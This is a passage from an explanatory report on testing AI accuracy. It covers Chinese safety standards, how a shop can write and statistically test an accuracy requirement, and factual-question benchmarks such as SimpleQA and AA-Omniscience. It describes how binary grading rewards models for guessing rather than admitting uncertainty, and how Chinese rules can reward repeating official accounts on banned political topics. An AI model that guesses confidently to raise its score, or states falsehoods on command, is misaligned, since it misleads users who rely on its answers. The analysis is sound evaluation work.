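A larger bank would not solve the problem, because the minimum for each risk is a number of questions, not a share of the bank. If a provider expanded its bank to 10,000 questions but kept only 40 on accuracy and helpfulness, a sample of 1,000 would contain about four of them. Failing all of these questions would push the pass rate below 90% only if they made up more than a tenth of the sample. A separate minimum score for accuracy would be a simpler remedy.

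### Mainstream perception as a yardstick

Mainstream perception is a practical way to judge answers about settled facts. Assessors can mark an answer about the capital of France without research, and they will nearly always agree. The method works less well when a popular belief is false. Many people think that humans use only 10% of their brains, so a chatbot that gives the scientifically correct answer contradicts a common belief.

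Clause 5.2 calls for agreement with both scientific knowledge and mainstream perception, without ranking them. Under A.5, content is inaccurate if it grossly conflicts with either one. Read literally, that rule could make the correction about brains count as inaccurate. Assessors would presumably side with the scientists, but a clear order of precedence would remove the doubt, and Liu and colleagues recommend one for every hallucination test. Medical advice raises a similar problem, because researchers may overturn an accepted treatment long before most people hear about it.

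Political questions are a more serious problem. The 31 risks include harming the national image and undermining national unity, and neither has an exception for true statements. Euronews (2024), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that China's rules had led its most popular chatbots to decline questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that Chinese companies must not let their chatbots give answers that could lead people to question Communist Party rule.

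The standard does not equate mainstream perception with the official view. It treats accuracy and political content in separate provisions but applies a single pass rate to both. On a banned subject, a model can therefore get a higher pass rate by repeating a false official account than by giving a truthful one.

### What regulators ask for in practice

Providers may run the tests themselves or hire an outside agency. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost all providers did their own testing. The authorities also test models before launch. Euronews reported that officials of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, asked models about political topics and President Xi Jinping. One company said its model had failed the first round for unclear reasons.

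Regulators often want more than the written minimum. Bit Wise reports that NetEase, a technology company that helps others comply, advised developers to write 5,000 to 10,000 test questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97%. A July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported that the regulator wanted 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether answers were safe, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline. About half of the second set concerned political ideology and criticism of the Party. Both accounts predate the final standard, and neither mentions a minimum score for accuracy.

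CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). In its summary, CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

Customers seldom see any test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have tested the others privately, but a hospital choosing a chatbot usually can't find out whether it scored 91% or 99%, or how it did on the accuracy questions.

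The Chinese authorities may eventually test for false answers more directly. They have started building a benchmark that addresses hallucinations as well as data leaks, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

### Accuracy metrics without a pass mark

China's detailed accuracy metrics are in another recommended standard, GB/T 45288. The first part of the series, the Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists five planned parts on large models. Part 2, the Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model* (2025), explains how to measure what a model can do and took effect on 28 February 2025.

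The method depends on the task. For mathematics problems, testers calculate the share of correct answers. For translations they use BLEU, and for summaries and rewritten text they use human ratings. Part 2 also gives a formula for ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the output and a reference text, even if other words come between them. The score combines the proportion of the reference that this sequence makes up with the proportion of the output that it makes up.

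Like BLEU and basic ROUGE, ROUGE-L can score a false answer higher than a true one. If the reference is "You can return the headphones until 2 April", the false version with "30 April" scores 0.88, while the true reply "The last day to send them back is 2 April" scores 0.33.

The human ratings are more useful. Raters give each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, then score eight qualities separately: relevance, completeness, usefulness, coherence, consistency, instruction-following, truthfulness and harmfulness. The top overall score requires an answer that is correct, free of padding and very close to what the user expected. The top truthfulness score requires full agreement with real-world facts. A reply that sends the customer to the returns policy would score high on truthfulness and low on usefulness, so a buyer could see both the strength and the fault. Political content counts under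 harmfulness and does not affect the truthfulness score.

The score descriptions still need work. An answer can get 4 out of 5 for truthfulness if its main facts are right but a detail such as a year or a figure is slightly wrong. A rater might therefore give the incorrect date "30 April" a 4, although the date is the whole answer. For completeness, a 4 means some information is missing but this has little effect on the reader, and a 3 means 60% is missing. An answer that leaves out a third of what the user needs fits neither description.

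Testers need at least 200 items for each ability. They run the test three times and average the results. They may use a model grader, but people must review its work. Under Part 2, they also test advanced abilities, such as mathematics and coding, only after a model has passed the basic ones, but the document doesn't specify a passing score.

Buyers must therefore choose their own threshold. *大语言模型金融领域应用评测指南* (Li Xiusheng, Mao Hang and colleagues, 2025), a guide to evaluating language models for finance, draws on Part 2 to help banks and other financial institutions around Chengdu and Chongqing compare models. A bank that follows the guide still has to decide how many wrong answers about loans it can accept.

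## How to write an accuracy requirement and test it

A buyer choosing a threshold can turn to three guides from 2026. In January, NIST issued AI 800-2, a draft on automated tests of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. Institutes from nine countries and the EU completed it in July. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is the most practical of the three because it covers finished applications such as chatbots, not just the models inside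 them.

All three are voluntary, and a buyer has to combine them. The International Network, for instance, does not cover how to build a new test or interpret the results.

### A requirement that a supplier can fail

Suppose the online shop from the headphones example is buying an assistant, and its draft contract reads "The assistant must give accurate answers." Any supplier could sign that, because it doesn't specify which answers, how accurate, or who decides. A testable version is longer:

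> When customers write in English about returns, delivery or repairs, no more than 2% of the assistant's answers contain a material error. An error is material if a customer who relied on the answer could lose money, lose a right or come to harm. Answers are checked against the shop's rules on the day of the question. The supplier must show with 95% confidence that the assistant meets the 2% limit, on questions that the shop draws at random from real chats and keeps secret until the test.

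The requirement begins with the users and the task. The International Network advises testers to define precisely what they are measuring and to acknowledge what they leave out. For example, a supplier that passes this test can't claim anything about questions in Polish. NIST observes that in many AI evaluations, testers do not state precisely what they measured.

The requirement must also define which replies count as "answers" in "2% of the assistant's answers". If the assistant makes six material errors in 500 replies but declines to answer 200 of the questions, its error rate is 1.2% of all replies and 2% of the replies that attempt an answer. The shop counts all replies, because that is what customers receive. Counting all replies lets a supplier lower the error rate by making the assistant decline more often, so the shop will need another requirement to prevent that.

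The definition of a material error determines which mistakes count. The answer "2 April, because the law gives you 30 days" has no material error, because the customer loses nothing by relying on it. A bare "2 April" is a material error if the customer has opened the headphones and the shop refuses opened ones. Other buyers would define material errors differently. The AI Verify Foundation (2025), which matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 testing firms, reports that tolerance for error is lower in a clinical application than in a customer service chatbot.

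IMDA recommends "hard gates" for outputs that could cause severe or irreversible harm, where even rare failures are unacceptable. The shop might set one for advice about overheating batteries, so that the assistant fails if it tells even one customer in the test to keep charging a swollen battery, whatever its overall score. Passing a hard gate shows only that the assistant handled the dangerous cases the testers thought to include, and IMDA acknowledges that an application may still fail on unusual ones.

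### Choosing the reference for truth

If testers have a correct answer for each question, IMDA recommends comparing the assistant's reply with it. If they don't, they can check whether the documents given to the assistant support every claim in the reply. This tests only faithfulness to the documents, so it misses errors in them. The shop therefore needs correct answers from someone who knows the current rules, each dated so that staff can update it when a rule changes.

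Faithfulness tests still help find the cause of an error. IMDA compares an assistant that looks up documents before it writes to a student in an open-book exam, who may open the wrong chapter or misread the right one. A tester who checks the retrieved passages separately can tell which mistake the assistant made. This check is useful even when the answer is right, because an assistant that retrieved an irrelevant page and guessed correctly may guess wrong next time.

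For longer answers, IMDA suggests splitting the text into separate claims and calculating two scores:

- Precision is the number of accurate claims divided by the number of claims in the answer.
- Completeness is the number of accurate claims divided by the number of claims in the correct answer.

IMDA gives the example of a headphone refund policy with five claims, one of which is that the customer pays for return shipping. If a reply leaves that out and gets the other four right, its precision is 100% and its completeness is 80%. IMDA says a question-answering service may put precision first, since users can ask again if an answer is incomplete. But a customer who doesn't know about the shipping charge has no reason to ask about it, so the shop should count the omission as a material error.

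### Drawing questions that resemble real use

Public benchmarks are cheap and allow comparisons, but a high score on general knowledge says little about how accurately a model will answer questions about a shop's returns policy. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on the construct validity of language model benchmarks, recommends measuring "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". If the shop's scoring program accepts "2 April" but rejects "April 2nd", the test measures formatting as well as accuracy.

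The shop's best source is a random sample of what customers really ask, spelling mistakes included. Before launch it can use old emails to its staff, although people may write differently to a machine. IMDA also suggests including questions where a wrong answer would do particular damage. These are worth testing, but they distort the overall rate if the shop simply mixes them in. Say refunds make up 10% of real questions and half of the test, and the assistant makes material errors in 8% of refund answers and 1% of the rest. The raw error rate in the test is 4.5%. Weighted by how often customers ask each kind of question, it is

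0.10 × 8% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.7%.

The 2% limit applies to the weighted figure. The 8% still matters, and the shop could set a separate, stricter limit for refunds.

The supplier must not adjust the assistant using the test questions. The International Network calls doing so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using two to five questions for a first look, 70–80% for adjustments and 20–30% for the final test. If the shop collected 500 questions, it would have 100 to 150 for the final test. To test with 500, it would need about 2,000 in total, though it may need fewer if it gives the supplier only a few hundred for adjustments.

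Testing with single questions also doesn't show how the system behaves in a longer conversation, for example when a customer argues with the first answer. IMDA recommends red teaming for these cases, but the failures red teaming finds don't belong in the 2% calculation, which needs representative questions.

### Choosing and checking the grader

A simple program can look for "2 April" in a reply, but it would also accept "The deadline is not 2 April but 30 April." A model grader can recognise different wordings of the same answer, though IMDA warns that such graders may give inconsistent marks or prefer longer replies. The International Network worries that automation will push testers towards questions that are easy to score by machine. A shop that tested only deadlines, for example, would not find out how the assistant handles a complaint.

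Both IMDA and the International Network want people to check a sample of the grader's marks. With a limit as low as 2%, small weaknesses in the grader matter a lot. If it misses one material error in three, it will find only four of six errors, which is enough to change the result of the shop's test.

A random sample of 100 answers from an assistant that errs 1.2% of the time would contain about one material error on average, too few to estimate how many the grader misses. The shop should therefore also give the grader answers with known errors, including missing conditions, because graders find omissions hardest to catch.

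### Setting a threshold and choosing the number of questions

IMDA tells organisations to set their threshold before testing, so that nobody changes it after seeing the results. It suggests comparing an application with human performance, similar products or its own previous version. The shop could check how often its staff give materially wrong answers and require the assistant to do at least as well. It should also work out how many customers could be affected. With a 2% limit, an assistant that answers 10,000 questions a month could give 200 customers materially wrong information.

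IMDA allows organisations to change the threshold after the test if they have evidence and document their reasons. Relaxing the threshold might be reasonable if staff now check every refund answer before the customer sees it. Buyers should not let the supplier make that decision alone.

The shop wants to show that the true error rate, across all such questions, is no more than 2%. Suppose it were exactly 2%. The chance of *n* correct answers in a row would then be 0.98 to the power *n*. For 149 answers this is

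0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.049,

or just under 5%. If the assistant answers 149 randomly chosen questions without a material error, the shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%. With 148 answers it would fall slightly short.

Suppose the shop tests 500 answers and finds six errors. The observed rate of 1.2% is below the 2% limit, but an assistant with a true rate of 2% would make six or fewer errors in about 13% of such tests, so the result could plausibly be luck. To account for this, statisticians calculate an upper confidence bound, the highest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. For six errors in 500, the one-sided 95% bound is about 2.4%, so the supplier has not shown that the assistant meets the requirement. The test doesn't show that the assistant fails the requirement either, because its true rate may well be 1.2%. Five errors would give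 a bound of 2.1%, which is still too high. Four would give 1.8%, and the assistant would pass.

A good assistant can also fail by bad luck, and a larger test makes this less likely. The International Network recommends a power analysis, a calculation of how likely a test is to detect what it is looking for. Here is one for an assistant whose true error rate is 1%, half the limit:

| Answers tested | Most material errors allowed | Chance that this assistant passes |
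|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 22% |
| 500 | 4 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 79% |

A test with 149 questions therefore takes little work but is unfair to a supplier whose assistant is good but not nearly perfect. Suppliers should not get unlimited attempts, because an assistant with a true error rate of exactly 2% has about a 3% chance of passing the 500-question test once, but about a 13% chance of passing at least one of five such tests.

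These numbers are larger than IMDA's rough guide of at least 30–50 questions for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one. IMDA intends the guide as general good practice. A small test can reveal obvious faults, but one with fewer than 149 questions can't support a 2% limit. IMDA estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 questions, but the correct figure is about 92,000. At that failure rate, a tester who asked 10,000 questions would have only a 63% chance of seeing a failure.

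### A separate limit for answers that don't help

An assistant that sends every customer to the returns page could pass the accuracy test with no errors. The shop therefore adds a requirement for expectation mismatch, which occurs when an answer leaves a customer without the information or help they asked for and the shop could have given. No more than 10% of answers may fail in this way. The supplier can show with 95% confidence that the assistant meets this limit if no more than 38 of 500 answers fail.

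The last part of that wording means that a clear refusal with the correct reason meets the requirement, even if it disappoints a customer who asks for a refund after 90 days. An honest "I can't see your order" also meets it, unless the customer has already given the delivery date.

The International Network advises testers to measure the components of a quality separately, or at least without confusing them. Graders can do this by assuming that all of an answer's statements are true when they judge whether it helps. "You have until 30 April" then counts as a material error and not as a mismatch, even though it ultimately fails to help the customer. Counting it under both headings would worsen both scores for a single fault.

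Averaging the two scores would be a mistake because it gives a customer having to ask again the same weight as a customer losing a refund. If one assistant makes material errors in 1% of answers and fails to help in 9%, and another makes material errors in 6% and fails to help in 4%, both average 5%. But the first is within both limits, while the second makes three times as many material errors as the contract allows.

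### Why to ask the same question more than once

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. The International Network notes that this happens even when testers set the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to zero. One cause is how a provider's computers process requests in batches.

If the assistant gives a wrong deadline in one out of ten replies to a common question, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the fault. With ten runs, the chance of missing it falls to 35%. IMDA recommends looking at the average, best and worst scores across runs. If money is short, testers can run the whole set once and repeat only the questions that produced borderline answers.

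Repeats do not replace new questions, however. If *n* is the number of questions and *k* the number of runs of each, the uncertainty in the average score (its variance) is

*B* / *n* + *W* / (*n* × *k*),

where *B* measures how much performance differs from one question to another and *W* how much it varies when the assistant answers the same question again. More runs reduce only the part with *W*. Fifty questions asked ten times and 500 questions asked once both produce 500 answers, but the *B* part is ten times larger in the test with 50 questions. A supplier that reports "500 answers tested" should therefore also report the number of different questions. The limits of four and 12 errors assume one answer per question.

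The result also applies only to the version the supplier tested. The same model can perform differently on another provider's computers, so the International Network wants testers to record the provider, the model version and the settings. IMDA recommends testing again after significant changes, such as a new model or new instructions to the assistant. A new returns policy would be another good reason for the shop to retest.

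### The test questions and the questions they represent

An accuracy of 98.8% can refer to 500 particular questions or to everything customers might ask. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. If the shop's assistant always gives the same reply to the same question, one run measures its benchmark accuracy exactly. It makes material errors on six of the 500 questions, but its error rate on all similar questions could still be as high as 2.4%. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise 98.8% and still fall short of the contract, which concerns customers' questions in general.

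Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy also need different calculations. Testers commonly divide the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, this gives a valid margin of error for generalized accuracy but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a fixed set of questions without good evidence that one is better on similar questions. If the shop tests only easy questions, its generalized accuracy describes only other easy questions, and no formula can correct for that.

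Keller and colleagues also try a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing, the generalized linear mixed model. It estimates how capable each language model is and how difficult each question is at the same time. In its simplest form, the probability *p* of a correct answer follows

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty.

A model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. The method treats the difficulties as a sample from a wider range, which lets testers draw conclusions about questions they haven't asked.

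They applied it to 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy estimates were similar to those from simpler methods but had narrower margins of error. Chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how difficult the questions were for the models, so a tester should be wary of using such labels to balance a test.

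A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one that asked whether an argument was logically valid. The averages don't show that the models were more consistent on the table task when they answered the same question repeatedly, but varied more from one question to the next. Someone who wanted a more precise score would therefore gain relatively more from adding new questions to the table task and from repeating the existing questions in the logic task.

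The added precision depends on assumptions about the data, although the method provides some ways to check them. For the shop, which has one assistant and few errors, counting errors on randomly chosen questions is easier to explain and harder for a supplier to dispute. Mixed models are more useful to an organisation that compares many systems on the same questions.

### What commenters want from the NIST draft

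NIST accepted comments on AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026 but does not plan to publish them, so outsiders can see only those that their senders have released. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons points out that certifiers, regulators and insurers increasingly rely on evaluation results. It asks NIST to address evaluation for certification and to acknowledge that many readers are not technical.

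NIST has not yet responded to the objection in a final version, and its announcement of the draft answers it only partly. In the announcement, NIST names technical staff as the primary audience but adds that everyone who uses evaluation reports can benefit from good practice. It also acknowledges that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" and asks when other methods would work better. In August NIST released a separate draft, AI 200-2, with a four-stage method that organisations can use to build assessments around their own goals. This method is closer to what a shop needs than a guide to benchmarks. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) invited comments on the draft until 6 October.

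The Box Commons is right about non-technical readers. The manager who decides whether to launch the assistant may never have heard of a confidence bound, and could wrongly conclude from "98.8% accurate" that the assistant has passed. A report could put the result plainly: "We found six material errors in 500 answers. The true rate could be as high as 2.4%, and our limit is 2%, so the assistant has not yet passed."

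## Benchmarks of short factual questions

A company that doesn't want to write its own test can look up models' scores on published benchmarks. The simplest benchmarks ask for a single fact, such as a date, a name or a number. Testers mark each reply as correct, wrong or an abstention, which is a refusal to answer or a reply such as "I don't know". These benchmarks measure factuality, usually from memory, without web search or documents.

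### From TruthfulQA to SimpleQA Verified

TruthfulQA, an early benchmark subtitled "Measuring how models mimic human falsehoods", tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. A model that repeated the myth that humans use only 10% of their brains would fail this kind of test. But many model errors are not popular myths. For example, there is no common misconception about a private person's birthday for a model to copy, so a test also needs obscure questions on which a model has to know the answer, guess or abstain.

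OpenAI released SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, in late 2024. It has 4,326 questions on subjects from geography to TV shows, according to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Bang and colleagues explain that each question must have one answer that evidence supports and that does not change over time. OpenAI made the questions hard because the best models got so many questions right on older tests, such as TriviaQA, that the scores no longer separated them. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50%.

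Some of SimpleQA's reference answers were wrong, however, which matters more as models improve. If 3% of the answers are wrong, a model that knows every fact scores about 97%, and a slightly worse model that shares the errors can beat it. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) filters and corrects the original set, leaving 1,000 questions that are better balanced, and gives the model grader clearer instructions. Scores on the smaller set are less precise. For a model that gets half the questions right, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 on the original 4,326 questions.

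The questions in FACTS Parametric, one of the tests in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), are about subjects that many users have shown interest in. The answers must appear in Wikipedia, which the models have probably seen in training. Each question either concerns a permanent fact or includes a date, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?", so that the correct answer does not change.

### How AA-Omniscience chooses and grades its questions

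Many of the latest figures come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. They count any wrong answer as a hallucination, even if the model's training data supported that answer, so "hallucination" here means a factual error on a question the model did not decline to answer.

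OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then filtered and revised them, and people reviewed the results. One draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases do, so the revised question asks for the 2020 Privy Council case. The process also removed some questions, including one that asked when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, which tests knowledge of a web page rather than of programming. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the questions were difficult enough.

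Before each question, the model receives an instruction to give only the answer, or to be clear that it does not know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A model grader then sorts the reply into one of four categories. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place:

| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| "24.8" | Correct |
| "25" | Partially correct |
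| "28.0 million Btu per short ton" | Incorrect |
| "I'm not certain of the exact value" | Not attempted |

The boundaries between grades are less clear than this table suggests. In the original grading instructions, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference is 28. If a model answers that it doesn't know who invented a thought experiment but that it could have been one of two philosophers, the grade is "not attempted". That seems fair if the model is reporting its uncertainty accurately, but it also lets a model name likely candidates without risking a penalty.

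The main score, now called the net score, is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

It runs from −100 to 100. Partial answers and abstentions neither add nor subtract anything.

Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and a newer grader, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had already published, and corrected ambiguous or mistaken ones. Most models score lower on version 1.1 because the questions are harder, so a lower score does not mean that a model got worse.

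### Three error rates from the same answers

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on the other 20. Its error rate could be any of three numbers:

| Denominator | Calculation | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Questions it attempted | 20 / 80 | 25% |
| Questions it did not answer correctly | 20 / 40 | 50% |

The 20% is the share of all questions that the model answers falsely. The 25% is the share of its answers that are false, which is more useful to a user who already has an answer and wonders whether to trust it. The 50% means that when the model doesn't have the right answer, it guesses wrongly as often as it abstains.

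Artificial Analysis uses the last denominator for its "hallucination rate". In full, the formula is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are wrong. The rate can even rise when a model improves. If the model in the example learned the answers to 10 of the questions on which it used to abstain, it would have 70 right answers, 20 wrong answers and 10 abstentions. Its hallucination rate would rise from 50% to 67%, although it gave no more wrong answers than before.

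### Results from October and November 2026

On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Each rate is a percentage of the questions that the model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort, the setting that lets them reason longest before answering. The Google models ran at high effort.

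The model with the best net score is Claude Fable 5.2. The leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page gives it 79% correct answers and a net score of 67, so it must have answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. The same arithmetic gives estimates for the other models:

| Model | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |
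| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 65–79% | about 12–21% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% |

The range for Astra is wide because the November announcement gives only its accuracy rank, second to Fable 5.2. The hallucination rate in the last column is misleading on its own. Fable 5.2 has a higher rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly and has fewer left to get wrong.

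Gemini 3 Pro was a more extreme case in late 2025. It led the original benchmark with 13 points, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported, but its hallucination rate was 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*. It got a little over half of the questions right and about 41% wrong. That is still a lot of errors, but far fewer than the nearly nine in ten false answers that the 88% figure could suggest.

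Models have improved quickly since Jackson and colleagues published their first results, when only three of 36 models scored above zero and the highest accuracy was 39%. By the autumn of 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 67% on the same version of the benchmark, according to Artificial Analysis.

An overall score can also hide differences between subjects. In the first results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. A hospital choosing between those three by their overall scores would have picked Claude 4.1 Opus, although Grok 4 did better on health questions. The benchmark is entirely in English and draws many of its sources from the US and the UK, so it provides little evidence of how well models answer health questions in other languages, such as Portuguese.

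### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

On a test that gives no points for "I don't know", a model loses nothing by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, compares two imaginary models to show how this affects leaderboards. Model A answers "I don't know" whenever it is unsure and never makes anything up. Model B has the same knowledge but guesses when unsure. Suppose both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and B guesses on the other 40 and gets four right. On an ordinary leaderboard, B scores 64 and A scores 60, even though B gave 36 false answers. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the one that guesses. On the net score used in AA-Omniscience, A gets 60 and B gets 28.

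Asking a model not to guess doesn't always work. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues doubt that special hallucination benchmarks will solve the problem if the main tests still reward guessing, because developers care most about the main tests. They would rather change how the main tests are scored. Artificial Analysis has made a modest change of this kind in its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one score. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the Index, with 10 percentage points for accuracy and 5 for the hallucination rate. A lower hallucination rate therefore helps a model's overall ranking only a little.

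### Making wrong answers cost points

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. The tester chooses a confidence target *t*, such as 0.75, and tells the model to answer only if it is more than 75% sure. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points.

This penalty makes honesty the best strategy. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its average score for answering is

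*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

Answering pays only if this is more than zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) turns the condition into

*p* × (1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*) × *t*,

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. A model that is 70% sure loses 0.2 and should abstain. The threshold is the same as when an abstention earns *t* points, but a penalty makes it more obvious that wrong answers do harm.

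The target lets the test reflect how much error a user will tolerate. Someone looking for pub quiz ideas may be happy with answers that are 50% likely to be right, since they will check them anyway. A pharmacist might want 99%, and at that target a wrong answer loses 99 points. The target is the lowest confidence at which the model should answer, so a target of 0.75 does not mean that a quarter of the answers will be wrong. The model may be almost certain of most of them.

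AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, which is equivalent to a target of 0.5. Applying larger penalties to the estimates for the models above changes their order:

| Model | No penalty | Target 0.5 (cost 1) | Target 0.75 (cost 3) | Target 0.9 (cost 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
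| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

At a target of 0.5, Fable 5.2 clearly scores highest. At 0.75, three models are too close to rank using rounded figures, and at 0.9 Argon scores highest even though it gives the fewest correct answers. Which of these models is most reliable therefore depends on how serious a mistake would be.

These scores assume that the models would give the same answers whatever the penalty. A proper test would state the target, so that models could abstain more often when it was high. In AA-Omniscience, models are told that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not how much better. A model that abstains whenever it is less than 80% confident follows that instruction sensibly, but scores lower than one that answers whenever it is at least 51% confident. Stating the target would remove this unfairness and also show whether a model can adjust to what different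 users need.

### Whether models know how sure they are

A confidence target only works if the model can judge its own chances. Calibration is the match between its confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. If it gives 100 answers with 75% confidence, about 75 of them should be right. Suppose instead that it feels 80% sure but is right only 60% of the time. With a target of 0.75 it will answer, and lose an average of

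0.4 × 3 − 0.6 = 0.6 points

each time. Testers can measure calibration by asking for a confidence score with each answer and then checking how many answers are right at each level of confidence. The standard instructions for HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions, ask for such a score.

The evidence on calibration is mixed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that models systematically overestimate their chances of being correct. Training may be part of the explanation. In its later stages, people rate a model's answers and often prefer a confident answer to a cautious one, so the model learns to sound confident. The format of the question probably matters too, because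 a model can judge its chances of being correct more easily when choosing between four options than when recalling an exact date.

A model can also be well calibrated without knowing much. One that answers every true-or-false question by coin toss and reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless. AA-Omniscience's net score reflects both knowledge and calibration, but it doesn't measure calibration directly because the benchmark records whether a model answered, not its confidence. A model's confidence can also differ from how confident its answer seems to a reader.

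### Does penalising errors make models less useful?

Most people would stop using a model that refused every question, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that it would have scored 0 on their benchmark, enough for fourth place out of 36. No real model came close to doing this, as even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. The best scores are now above 60, so refusing everything would no longer earn a high rank. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer, which is equivalent to a target of one third.

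A model can, however, easily achieve a low hallucination rate by declining almost every question. On the original version of the benchmark, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Anyone who uses the rate to choose a model should therefore also look at accuracy, just as the online shop in the earlier example needs limits on both unhelpful answers and errors.

A model can become more cautious and still answer more questions correctly. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Google's Carbon answered 10 percentage points more of the questions correctly than its predecessor, Argon, but its share of wrong answers also rose, from about 2% to about 5%. Which of the two Google models is more useful depends on how much harm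 the extra errors do.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

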